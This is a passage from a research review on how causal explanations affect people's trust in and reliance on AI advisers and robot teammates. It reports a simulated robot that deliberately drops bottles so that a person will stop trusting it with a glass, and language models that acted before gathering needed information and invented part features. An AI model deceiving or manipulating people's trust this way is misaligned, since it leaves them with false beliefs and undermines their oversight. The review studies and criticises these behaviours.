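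Some answers that the researchers marked as wrong may have been sensible. Someone who doubts that Jane will stick to a diet has a reason to suggest a walk instead. But people who saw no diagram could have had the same doubt, so that doubt alone doesn't explain why causal information made such answers more common.

Among people given no extra information, those who relied on their prior knowledge, experience or what seemed feasible tended to choose correctly. Among people who saw a diagram, relying on these did not predict a correct choice, and those who said they had relied on the diagram alone did best. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues also asked how the information compared with what participants already believed. Among people who read the text, those who found it partly matched their beliefs tended to choose worse, and those who found it didn't match at all tended to choose better.

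The researchers think a partial match is difficult because people have to reconcile two sets of causes, whereas people whose beliefs don't match at all can ignore the new information. This is plausible, but the study was exploratory and did not measure whether participants' beliefs were true. The people who found a partial match may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Existing beliefs also affect how much people trust a causal diagram. In *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh had 150 people rate diagrams of eight topics, such as why hair turns grey, on a scale from 0 to 6. Average trust was 4.27 for complete diagrams. It fell to 3.95 when the researchers removed the cause people most often think of, which for grey hair is ageing, and rose to 4.50 when they removed the cause people mention least, such as illness.

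The differences are small, but they are a problem for the hope that causal explanations will lead to deserved trust. People trusted a diagram more when it left out a genuine cause they hadn't expected. They were also more likely to suspect that the designer lacked knowledge when a familiar cause was missing. In a second experiment, however, removing one step from a longer chain of causes did not change trust. Many participants thought the rest of the chain implied the missing step. An AI can therefore probably shorten its causal chains without losing trust, but leaving out a whole line of influence is riskier.

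### Reading causes into a prediction

All these experiments gave people causal information that was meant to be correct. But many AI systems only predict outcomes and don't model their causes, and people may still draw causal conclusions from these systems' explanations. Tešić and Hahn tested this in two experiments with 364 people, reported in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022).

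Participants imagined advising their friend Tom, who wants a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise salaries, such as an advanced degree. Some are more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse, and others have little to do with salary, such as owning an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI used these factors to predict whether people earn at least £30,000 and had predicted that Tom earned less. A third group also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse.

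For each factor, participants answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For penthouses, for example, they rated whether they would expect people with one to earn more, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom rent one in the hope of raising his salary. Only the last question is about the effect of an intervention.

In the first experiment, with 93 people, the explanations made participants significantly more willing to recommend these actions. But they did not significantly change how well participants thought the factors predicted salary, compared with learning only the AI's prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have changed beliefs about causes specifically. The effect was relatively small, and the explanations made no significant difference for getting an advanced degree or choosing between the public and private sectors, which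 people already thought affected pay.

Changing Tom's file to say that he lived in a penthouse would have changed the imaginary AI's prediction, but actually moving into one would have raised his rent without raising his pay.

The second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect and tested a remedy. Some participants read a short note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations, not the causes of higher salaries. The note made them less willing to recommend the actions, and about as willing as people who had seen the AI's prediction without explanations.

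This is an easy and useful precaution for systems that only predict. But the note lowered recommendations for almost every factor, and a general warning doesn't show which of the nine would help Tom. He could learn from an AI with a correct causal model of salaries that a degree may help and a penthouse won't. The problem that Zheng and colleagues found would then arise, because Tom would have to combine the AI's model with everything he already believes about pay.

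### From diagrams to AI collaborators

Of these experiments, only Tešić and Hahn's gave people an AI adviser, and that AI did not recommend anything. Participants mostly saw a diagram once, made a hypothetical choice for a stranger and never learned how it turned out. A doctor who works with the same AI every day could ask it questions, see some results and learn which parts of its diagrams to focus on. The AI would usually also recommend a treatment, so she wouldn't have to find the answer in a diagram. If general diagrams distract people from good choices, a recommendation might prevent many of the resulting mistakes.

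It would not remove the difficulty altogether, because the doctor still has to compare the causes the AI gives with those she believes in to decide whether to accept the recommendation. This could be hardest for experts, who have the most beliefs to reconcile with the AI's model and are also best placed to notice its mistakes. If the model only partly matches their beliefs and this confuses them, causal explanations might make them reject good advice they would otherwise have followed.

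But having diabetes or a pension is different from being trained to treat diabetes or manage pensions. Müller describes a 2013 study by de Kwaadsteniet and colleagues in which causal diagrams helped both expert clinicians and novices diagnose mental disorders. With a diagram, they looked for symptoms from several causal chains instead of focusing on closely related symptoms that together provide little more information than one alone.

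Causal information does not always help people who lack experience, either. Müller's participants evaluated treatments for problems with horses' hooves, a subject they knew little about. Detailed diagrams made them slightly less sceptical of treatments that address the cause of a problem, but they still preferred those that only remove its symptoms.

Defenders of causal explanations can reply that an AI could tailor its diagrams to each person. Zheng and colleagues suggest asking people what they believe and building diagrams from their answers. Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation provides a formal basis for this, because it depends on what the listener already knows. But the AI would have to find out what each person actually knows, and people's own estimates may not help. In Zheng and colleagues' fourth experiment, people who rated their knowledge of diabetes highly did slightly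 worse on a test of it.

Fitting an explanation to someone's beliefs can mean correcting those beliefs or merely agreeing with them. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that public health officials include in their explanations factors that people wrongly believe are causes, and mark them as having no effect. For example, a leaflet about colds could show that cold air doesn't cause them. If the leaflet didn't mention cold air, readers might conclude that its writers had overlooked it.

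The doctors in the earlier hospital example believe that the drug is harmful because treated patients recover less often than untreated ones. A standard diagram of severity, treatment and recovery would only partly match their beliefs. An explanation tailored to those beliefs could first confirm what the doctors have seen, then point out that most of the treated patients were severely ill to begin with. None of these experiments tested such explanations. An AI that learned only to give explanations people trust might leave out severity because the doctors didn't expect to see it, and the doctors would go on withholding the drug.

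## Do explanations raise trust only when the AI is right?

An explanation can make people trust an AI more, and even improve their decisions a little, while making them worse at noticing its mistakes. Suppose an AI advises a doctor on 100 choices between two treatments and recommends the right one 80 times. The doctor makes the final decisions, first without explanations and then, on 100 similar cases, with them. She says she trusts the AI more when it explains its advice.

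| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers she accepts (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 78 |

With only two treatments, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so she scores 64 + 12 = 76 without explanations and 76 + 2 = 78 with them. The AI alone would score 80. Explanations make her less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Without them she accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and with them she accepts 95% and 90%. The company that sells the AI could still truthfully report that explanations raised both trust and accuracy.

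Her score is 80, plus the wrong answers she rejects, minus the right answers she rejects, so she improves on the AI only if most of her rejections are justified. Without explanations, 12 of her 28 rejections were justified. With explanations, only 2 of 6 were. Her score rose because she rejected less advice, even though she became worse at choosing what to reject.

The gain also requires a fairly accurate AI. If she kept the same acceptance rates, explanations would help only with an AI that is right at least 77% of the time. With an AI that is right half the time, they would lower her score from 70 to about 53. A hospital could test explanations on an accurate AI, find a benefit, and then do harm by adding them to a less accurate one.

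### Measuring reliance case by case

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen measured over-reliance, and eight measured under-reliance. In the doctor's case, accuracy rises only from 76% to 78%, which hides a rise in over-reliance from 40% to 90% and a fall in under-reliance from 20% to 5%.

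Even these figures can mislead, because a person who accepts a wrong answer might have reached it without the AI. Most of the experiments therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Suppose the doctor's own first answers are right in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI is right, and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. Two newer measures count only the cases where she and the AI start out disagreeing and one of them is right:

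- Relative AI reliance is how often she switches when she was wrong and the AI is right. It rises from 4 in 20 without explanations to 16 in 20 with them.
- Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she was right and the AI is wrong. It falls from 12 in 12 to 2 in 12.

When the AI gave no explanations, she accepted eight wrong answers from it, but she had already made the same mistakes herself, so its advice never misled her. With explanations, she gave up ten correct answers for wrong ones.

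Ten of the 22 experiments used this newer approach, and ten used the older one. The other two classified the AI's influence on each decision as beneficial or harmful. These differences make it hard to compare "over-reliance" across experiments. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, who may have less basis than doctors for rejecting advice.

### What a questionnaire misses

People usually rate their trust in a system as a whole, but to rely on it appropriately they must treat its good and bad advice differently. Raees and Papangelis note that people can report high trust in a system because it agrees with them, which happens just as easily when both are wrong. They conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

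In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues found that ratings and behaviour do not always match. In their experiment, 218 people rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw an AI's score for how well the applicant suited the job. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score.

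The bars for the low scores were wrong in the same direction as the scores. In one case, they showed an applicant's English and final grade counting against him, although his CV on the same page listed fluent English and an above-average grade. Hunsicker and colleagues expected such contradictions to help people notice the error.

The charts increased people's reliance on the AI only when it was wrong. When its scores were accurate, the charts made little difference to people's own ratings of the applicants. When the scores were too low, people who saw the charts gave ratings closer to those scores than people who did not. The charts also made people feel that they understood the AI better, but hardly affected how much they said they trusted it, so a researcher who looked only at the trust ratings would have concluded that the charts had no effect.

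This result needs to be replicated because it comes from an exploratory analysis done after the main prediction about explanations had failed. Ratings and behaviour may differ partly because people tend to stay near a number they have just seen. Someone who rates an applicant at 45% because the AI's estimate was 35% may not regard that as trusting the AI.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

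Early experiments often found that explanations improved people's decisions, but they used AIs that were much better than people at the task. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions like those on US law school admission tests. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the review or gave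 a short written argument for an answer to the logic question.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw its explanation. People and AI together did better than either alone, but the explanation didn't add to this improvement. It didn't significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more in both cases. On book reviews, though, people caught slightly more of the AI's mistakes with explanations. Most of those mistakes were easy to spot, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing a few obvious errors.

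Better explanations didn't solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI's highlights with ones a person had chosen, and participants liked these more but scored no higher. The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with these recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, since someone who rejects an answer still has to find a better one.

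Confidence scores are a demanding comparison for explanations, which have to give people information that the scores do not. A score quickly indicates when to be careful, and some participants used it as a rule, for example by accepting anything above 85%.

### When a language model explains its answer

People now get many explanations from language models, which can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

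Palod and colleagues divided participants into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the model's answers. The second also saw its full written reasoning, and the third saw a summary of that reasoning. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that participants judged correct.

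| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and the one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, who were close to guessing. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones.

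Only the one-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers, by about 4 points. The two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce differences this large. Two-sided arguments look promising, but the two-sided highlights that Bansal and colleagues tested did not significantly improve decisions.

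False trust is also a poor measure for comparing AIs because it depends on how often each AI is right. If people who saw the full reasoning kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, but the AI was right 95% of the time, their false trust would drop from 42% to about 4%, even though they would still accept more than half of its mistakes.

The study's most worrying result is that participants rated one-sided arguments as the best guide to how the AI had reached its answer, even though those arguments contained no information about it. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the passages of full reasoning. The one-sided arguments came from a separate model instructed only to explain why the given answer was correct.

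People judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't find the reasoning helpful. Confusing reasoning may have been more common when the model was wrong, in which case people were right to distrust it.

### Experts with practice

Skilled people who work repeatedly with the same AIs can do much better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament where each team had two AI teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time, but their final answers were right 82% of the time. They rarely gave up a correct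 answer for a wrong one from an AI. When the two AIs disagreed, teams became much better at choosing the right one as the tournament went on.

Explanations played only a small part in this success. An experienced player who watched the recordings found that when teams revised an answer with the AIs' help, they cited an explanation as their reason in 4.4% of cases, agreement between the AIs in 55%, and their own knowledge in 35%.

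The players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question seemed to help players abandon wrong answers. The study was observational, so the AIs that cited clues may just have been better at answering. But a player can compare a clue with the question in seconds, and some researchers think this ease of checking is what makes an explanation useful.

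### The cost of checking

People often don't check explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. After a first guess, participants saw an AI's prediction and, in most groups, how much each fact about the student had influenced it. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people tested missed it. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

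People had little reason to read that explanation, because the case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. In general, they spent about half as long on a prediction that agreed with theirs as on one that didn't.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people skip explanations when checking them is not worth the effort. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI chose the correct exit 80% of the time, and its explanation was a highlighted route from the start to the exit it chose. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

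In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which took a long time to solve by hand, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw it. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") did not help in mazes of any size, because people had to trace it themselves. When the highlighting changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

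People accepted fewer wrong exits when the researchers paid them 50 cents for a correct answer instead of 1 cent. Accepting every AI suggestion already gives the right exit 80% of the time, so checking can add at most 20 percentage points. That is worth at most 10 cents per maze with the larger reward and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. If the AI were right 98% of the time, checking would be worth at most 1 cent even with the larger reward. Making an AI more accurate therefore gives people less reason to check it, so they may miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

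Fok and Weld (2023) extend this argument in *In Search of Verifiability*, claiming that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A completed sudoku, for example, is hard to produce but easy to check. In their table of 29 earlier results, explanations allowed such checking in five, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. People and AI together also did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did as well without the explanations.

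The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as checkable. For instance, they count written arguments as checkable for quiz questions but not for the logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study. The experiment with job applicants also fits this account poorly. Participants could have compared the bars with the CV on the same page, but the bars still drew them towards the wrong scores. Either the comparison took more effort than they wanted to make, or an easy check is not enough to stop people from following wrong scores.

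### When a cause can be checked

A causal explanation rarely proves a medical decision correct as directly as a route through a maze proves that the exit is correct. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a drug because the patient is severely ill and the drug raises recovery among severely ill patients from 30% to 50%. The doctor can check at the bedside whether the patient is severely ill, but to check the drug's effect she would need a trial or a trustworthy report of one.

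Whether the explanation helps her therefore depends on where the adviser's mistakes come from. Suppose the adviser is wrong about 20 patients in 100. She checks the severity recorded in each patient's file, rejects the advice if it is recorded wrongly, and accepts the advice otherwise. If wrong severity entries cause 15 of the 20 mistakes, she makes 95 correct decisions. If they cause only five, she makes 85 correct decisions and accepts 15 wrong recommendations after her check seemed to confirm them.

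An easy check can even support bad advice. In the earlier hospital example, doctors can use their own records to confirm the naive adviser's claim that treated patients recover less often. They would see that this is no reason to withhold the drug only if they questioned the causal assumption, which is the hardest part of the explanation to check.

A plausible causal explanation is likely to do no more than persuade people when they already believe in the cause it cites and it gives them nothing new to examine. For example, "because she is severely ill" sounds to any doctor like a good reason to treat a patient. A doctor who doesn't examine the patient has learned only that the AI gave a reason the doctor would accept.

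Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" here, because a valid route proves that an exit is correct even if the AI found it some other way. They are right about single decisions that people can check. For example, the neural network gave the drug according to patients' wards, but its surrogate gave severity as the reason. If a doctor is told that severe patients get the drug and finds that her untreated patient is severe, she can correct the mistake even though the explanation misdescribes the network.

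But she would have to examine every patient to be safe. She would have learned from a faithful explanation that the network was only reading the ward code, and could have stopped consulting it. Trust matters most for answers people can't easily verify, and they need to know how the AI works to decide when to rely on those.

### How far the results apply to causal explanations

The experiments in this section that compared right with wrong AI advice did not use explanations drawn from a causal model. Most studies that did use such explanations measured other outcomes.

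| Experiment | Explanation | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Highlighted words, written arguments | Accepted or rejected advice |
| Palod and colleagues | A model's reasoning, written arguments | Judged whether answers were right |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Influence of each feature | Rated applicants after seeing a score |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Routes through a maze | Accepted or rejected advice |
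| Madumal and colleagues | Drawn from a causal model | Predicted an agent's moves |
| Druce and colleagues | Drawn from a causal model | Chose when to let an AI command a squad |

The study by Druce and colleagues comes closest to filling the gap, because players had to decide when the AI should be in charge. Their scores improved after they studied the explanations, but a total score can rise for the same reason that the doctor's rose from 76 to 78. The closest evidence on counterfactual explanations is the study by Silva and colleagues, in which hand-written explanations did not significantly change how often people took an agent's advice.

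Some of the negative results probably apply to causal explanations too. If people spend less than five seconds on an explanation, it makes little difference whether it came from a causal model. The written arguments for the logic questions made people accept more wrong answers, and they are fairly similar to causal explanations because they connect reasons to a conclusion in ordinary language. Anyone who expects causal explanations to avoid this effect should explain what would prevent it.

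The results for feature scores are weaker evidence about causal explanations. A bar chart can show that English skills lowered an applicant's score, but not why those skills should matter for the job or what would happen if they improved. A causal explanation can supply both, which gives an expert more to check against what she knows. But most participants in these experiments were not experts in the task, and might have been unable to use this information even if they had received it.

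An experiment could separate the two accounts by giving doctors an AI adviser that errs in two known ways. In some cases, the adviser would rely on a wrong entry in the patient's file, which the doctor could correct at the bedside. In others, it would be wrong about what the drug does. If causal explanations help by making answers easier to check, doctors who see them should reject more of the first kind of bad advice than doctors who don't, but no more of the second. If the explanations merely persuade, doctors who see them should accept more of both.

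## Can trust run both ways between people and AI?

Members of a team often cannot finish a job without one another, whereas a doctor can ignore an AI adviser and decide alone. For example, a rescue robot too weak to move a rock needs a person's help, and it wastes time if it asks someone who is unable or unwilling to come. The last premise of the argument for causal models is that an AI can model people, much as people model the AI, to judge who is able and willing to help.

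### Can she do it, and will she?

Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, use "artificial trust" for a machine's belief about how far it can depend on a teammate for a particular task. The belief mainly concerns whether the person can do the task and whether she will. A robot can use both estimates to divide the work. Suppose a robot and a rescuer have two jobs to do at the same time, and the robot estimates these chances of success:

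| | Rescuer | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the doorway | 90% | 80% |
| Search the room | 80% | 50% |

If the rescuer clears the doorway and the robot searches the room, they can expect to complete 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 jobs. If they swap, they can expect 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the robot should clear the doorway even though she is better at it. But if she dislikes searching smoky rooms and does it only half the time when asked, her chance of completing the search falls from 80% to 40%. The second plan then yields only 1.2 jobs, which makes the first plan better.

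Willingness is harder to estimate than ability. Centeio Jorge and colleagues point out that it can depend on the task, because people may prefer whatever is nearest, least tiring or most familiar. They also see no way to check directly whether a machine's estimate matches the person's real trustworthiness, so they would judge the estimate by the team's results and the person's satisfaction. These goals can conflict, since a robot that takes over every job the rescuer dislikes may please her but slow the rescue. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) identifies a related problem as a key challenge, how an AI should decide which human input to trust and which to disregard when the two disagree.

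Whether such an estimate counts as trust depends on the definition. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as continually setting and updating a policy for dealing with another agent in risky situations, which a machine can do. Lee and See's definition requires an attitude and some vulnerability. The robot has nothing of its own to lose if the rescuer lets it down, although the victim does. Mutual trust between a person and a current AI is therefore unequal, because both depend on each other to get the job done but only the person takes a personal risk.

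### Getting to know a partner

A robot that misjudges what people can do will also misjudge what they want. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) studies a shopping task in which only the person knows what is on the list. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the list includes a bottle of cleaning fluid, and that the person would pick it up 90% of the time if it were on the list and 10% of the time if not. When she leaves it on the table, the robot's estimate that it is on the list drops to 10%. But if she is unable to pick it up, leaving it there is no evidence about the list, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

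Their robot therefore estimates what the person wants, what she can do, and what she thinks the robot can do. It estimates ability by counting successes and failures. It also receives a small reward for making her beliefs about it more accurate, so it sometimes uses a turn to show her that it cannot do something, for example by hovering over a bag of sweets that is too small for its gripper.

Lee and colleagues compared this robot with one that estimated people's wishes but not anyone's abilities. They recruited 28 people for five rounds of shopping and analysed data from 24. Teams with the first robot scored significantly higher over the last three rounds, and by the end people trusted it more (p = 0.037). Their beliefs about its abilities had also become more accurate. However, they were not significantly more likely to feel that the robot trusted them or understood their abilities and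 intentions. The robot's calculations included trust in both directions, but the experiment did not show that people noticed. With about 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### A robot that plans around trust

Estimating a person's trust also allows a robot to change it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot clear a table while a person watched and could step in to move any object herself. The team scored nothing when she stepped in. Otherwise the score depended on the object:

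| | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bottle | 1 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 |

If she thinks the robot will succeed with probability p, letting it move the glass is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. For the can, the threshold is 67%, but she loses nothing by letting the robot try a bottle. To be trusted with the glass, the robot should therefore move the bottles first and let her see it succeed.

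Chen and colleagues had the robot compute this strategy from a small causal model of the person instead of programming it directly. In the model, the robot's successes and failures change the person's trust, and that trust affects her decision to step in. The researchers estimated both effects from 222 people's choices and trust ratings. The robot cannot observe trust, so it infers a probable level from what the person does and chooses the actions with the best expected score over the whole task.

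The planning robot left the glass until last, while a robot that ignored trust started with it. People stepped in to save the glass less often with the planning robot, by 31% in an online experiment with 201 participants and by 71% in an experiment with 20 participants and a real robot. Teams with the planning robot also scored significantly higher in both experiments. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the benefit came from choosing when to rely on people's trust.

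The robot never dropped anything in these experiments. Chen and colleagues then simulated one that would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would lose 7.8 points on average, so the person ought to step in. The simulated robot starts with the can to see whether she intervenes. If she doesn't, it infers that she trusts it too much and deliberately drops the bottles, so that she will stop it from touching the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan designed to maximize her trust.

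The result is a good argument against maximising trust, and *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) similarly proposes that robots aim for enough trust to complete the task. But the robot prevents one mistake by causing another, because the person now wrongly believes that it is bad with bottles. Chen and colleagues represent trust as a single number, so their model cannot distinguish well-founded doubts about the glass from unfounded doubts about the bottles. They chose deliberate failure because their robot arm could not speak. A robot that could say "I usually drop glasses" would get the same help without misleading anyone, and the person would also know what to do about the next glass.

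### Explaining one's own attitudes

Nirenburg, Ferguson and McShane (2025), researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argue in *Mutual Trust in Human–AI Teams Relies on Metacognition* that mutual trust requires AI agents to explain the causes and effects of events and attitudes, including their own. To do this, the agents need metacognition, the ability to monitor their own knowledge and reasoning. Metacognition in turn requires a large store of explicit knowledge: general facts, memories of particular events, and the meanings of words.

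The argument is most convincing when something has gone wrong. Suppose a robot asks a rescuer for help and she doesn't answer. She may have been carrying a victim, missed the message, or thought the request was a mistake. A robot that only counts replies will lower its estimate of her reliability by the same amount in all three cases. If it can work out the cause, it can wait in the first case, repeat the message in the second, and reconsider its plan in the third. When the robot refuses a request, she likewise needs to know whether it cannot do the job, has a more urgent one, or does not understand what she wants.

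The conclusion that mutual trust "relies on" metacognition is a stronger claim. The shopping robot estimated people's abilities by counting, and people came to trust it more without any account of its attitudes. People can also trust one another without a causal explanation. The National Academies point out that trust depends partly on reputation, including gossip. Counting and reputation work less well in new situations, where an explanation of past failures helps predict which will recur.

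### OntoAgent and HARMONIC

Nirenburg and McShane's group has spent years building agents that reason with explicit knowledge. *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes their OntoAgent architecture. The agent translates everything it sees or hears into statements built from a fixed stock of concepts and stores them in memory. It reasons over these statements to choose an action, then carries it out or puts its answer into words.

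*HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024) connects OntoAgent to a robot and divides the robot's control into two layers. OntoAgent is the slower "strategic" layer, which plans, talks and explains. A faster "tactical" layer moves the robot and avoids collisions without waiting for the strategic layer. OntoAgent has a model of the world with 9,000 concepts, a dictionary of about 25,000 word and phrase meanings, and profiles of each teammate's role, skills and preferences. It is also meant to assess how trustworthy its teammates are.

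Oruganti and colleagues write that current robots "fall short of being trusted because they are unable to generate causal explanations". They first demonstrated HARMONIC in a simulated flat, where a ground robot and a drone searched for a man's lost keys while on-screen panels showed the robots' reasoning. The demonstration showed that the parts work together but did not measure whether the explanations made anyone trust the robots more.

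The group's later work compares OntoAgent with language models. In *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026), a robot helps a ship's mechanic, Daniel, with an overheating engine:

1. OntoAgent looks up causes of overheating and suggests a blocked pipe or a faulty thermostat, with equal confidence in each.
2. It searches the maintenance logs, which show that the thermostat is too old.
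3. Daniel tells it to fetch a new one. Its plan requires a description of the part, which it lacks, so it asks him.
4. It chooses a command that lets the fast layer look for the part and stop on finding it. The alternative command sends the robot to a location and relies on the slow layer to stop it, by which time it has driven past.

The researchers then replaced OntoAgent with six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model had five attempts using only its own knowledge and five in which it could look up written versions of OntoAgent's procedures.

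| | OntoAgent | Models alone | Models with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before getting the information it needed | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the part | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Used causal knowledge before the logs to suggest causes | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Chose the right search command | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

The first two rows describe faults that would matter to any teammate. With the procedures, the models also expressed uncertainty in 93% of attempts, up from 43%, but they stated just as many false facts. Daniel would learn little from a partner that says it is unsure almost every time.

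The comparison favours OntoAgent, however. Its figures are a reference standard, and the tests measure how closely the models matched behaviour that its builders had designed into it. Reading the logs before suggesting a cause counted against a model, though a human mechanic might reasonably do the same. The tests used only one scenario and six models, which newer ones have since replaced. Oruganti and colleagues conclude that a system like OntoAgent should keep authority over decisions. A narrower remedy would be a simple program that blocks any command to fetch a part until somebody has described the part.

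The study did not measure people's trust. Its results are evidence about whether a robot deserves trust in this task, but they don't show whether Daniel would trust OntoAgent more, whether its explanations would be the reason, or whether OntoAgent could tell when to trust him.

### Correcting the other person's map

Partners can disagree about a plan because they have different information. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) consider a robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside with an old map. The best plan on the robot's map may look foolish on hers. The robot can follow a plan that makes sense to her, but that plan may be slower or even impossible. It can instead keep its own plan and correct her map until she can see that the plan is best, which they call model reconciliation.

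Suppose her map shows three routes to a victim, taking 10, 15 and 20 minutes. Rubble blocks the first two, so the robot takes the third. A cupboard elsewhere in the building is also blocked. The robot could explain its choice in several ways:

- It could report every difference between the maps, including the cupboard.
- It could report only differences that concern the actions in its plan. Here there are none, because the third route is just as she thinks it is, and she would still wonder why the robot didn't take a shorter one.
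- It could report the smallest set of differences that makes its plan the best one on her map, which means both blocked routes and nothing else.

The last kind is a "minimally complete" explanation. It resembles the contrastive explanations discussed earlier, and like Halpern and Pearl's definition, it depends on what the listener already knows. It can also stop working when the robot later reveals something else. Suppose a hole in a wall has opened a five-minute shortcut, but there is rubble behind it. If the robot mentions the hole while explaining another plan, its original route will look wrong again until it also mentions the rubble. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define another kind that stays valid whatever the robot reveals afterwards.

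In a test of whether people explain plans in this way, 22 participants played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's map for 12 plans. Twelve participants only had to show that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. These results support the method as a description of how people explain plans when time or space is limited. The study did not test whether a commander who receives such corrections relies on the robot more appropriately.

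This form of reconciliation goes only one way, changing the commander's model to fit the robot's. If she has heard by radio that a crew has just cleared the first route, the robot will "correct" her even though she is right.

### Rewarding agreement

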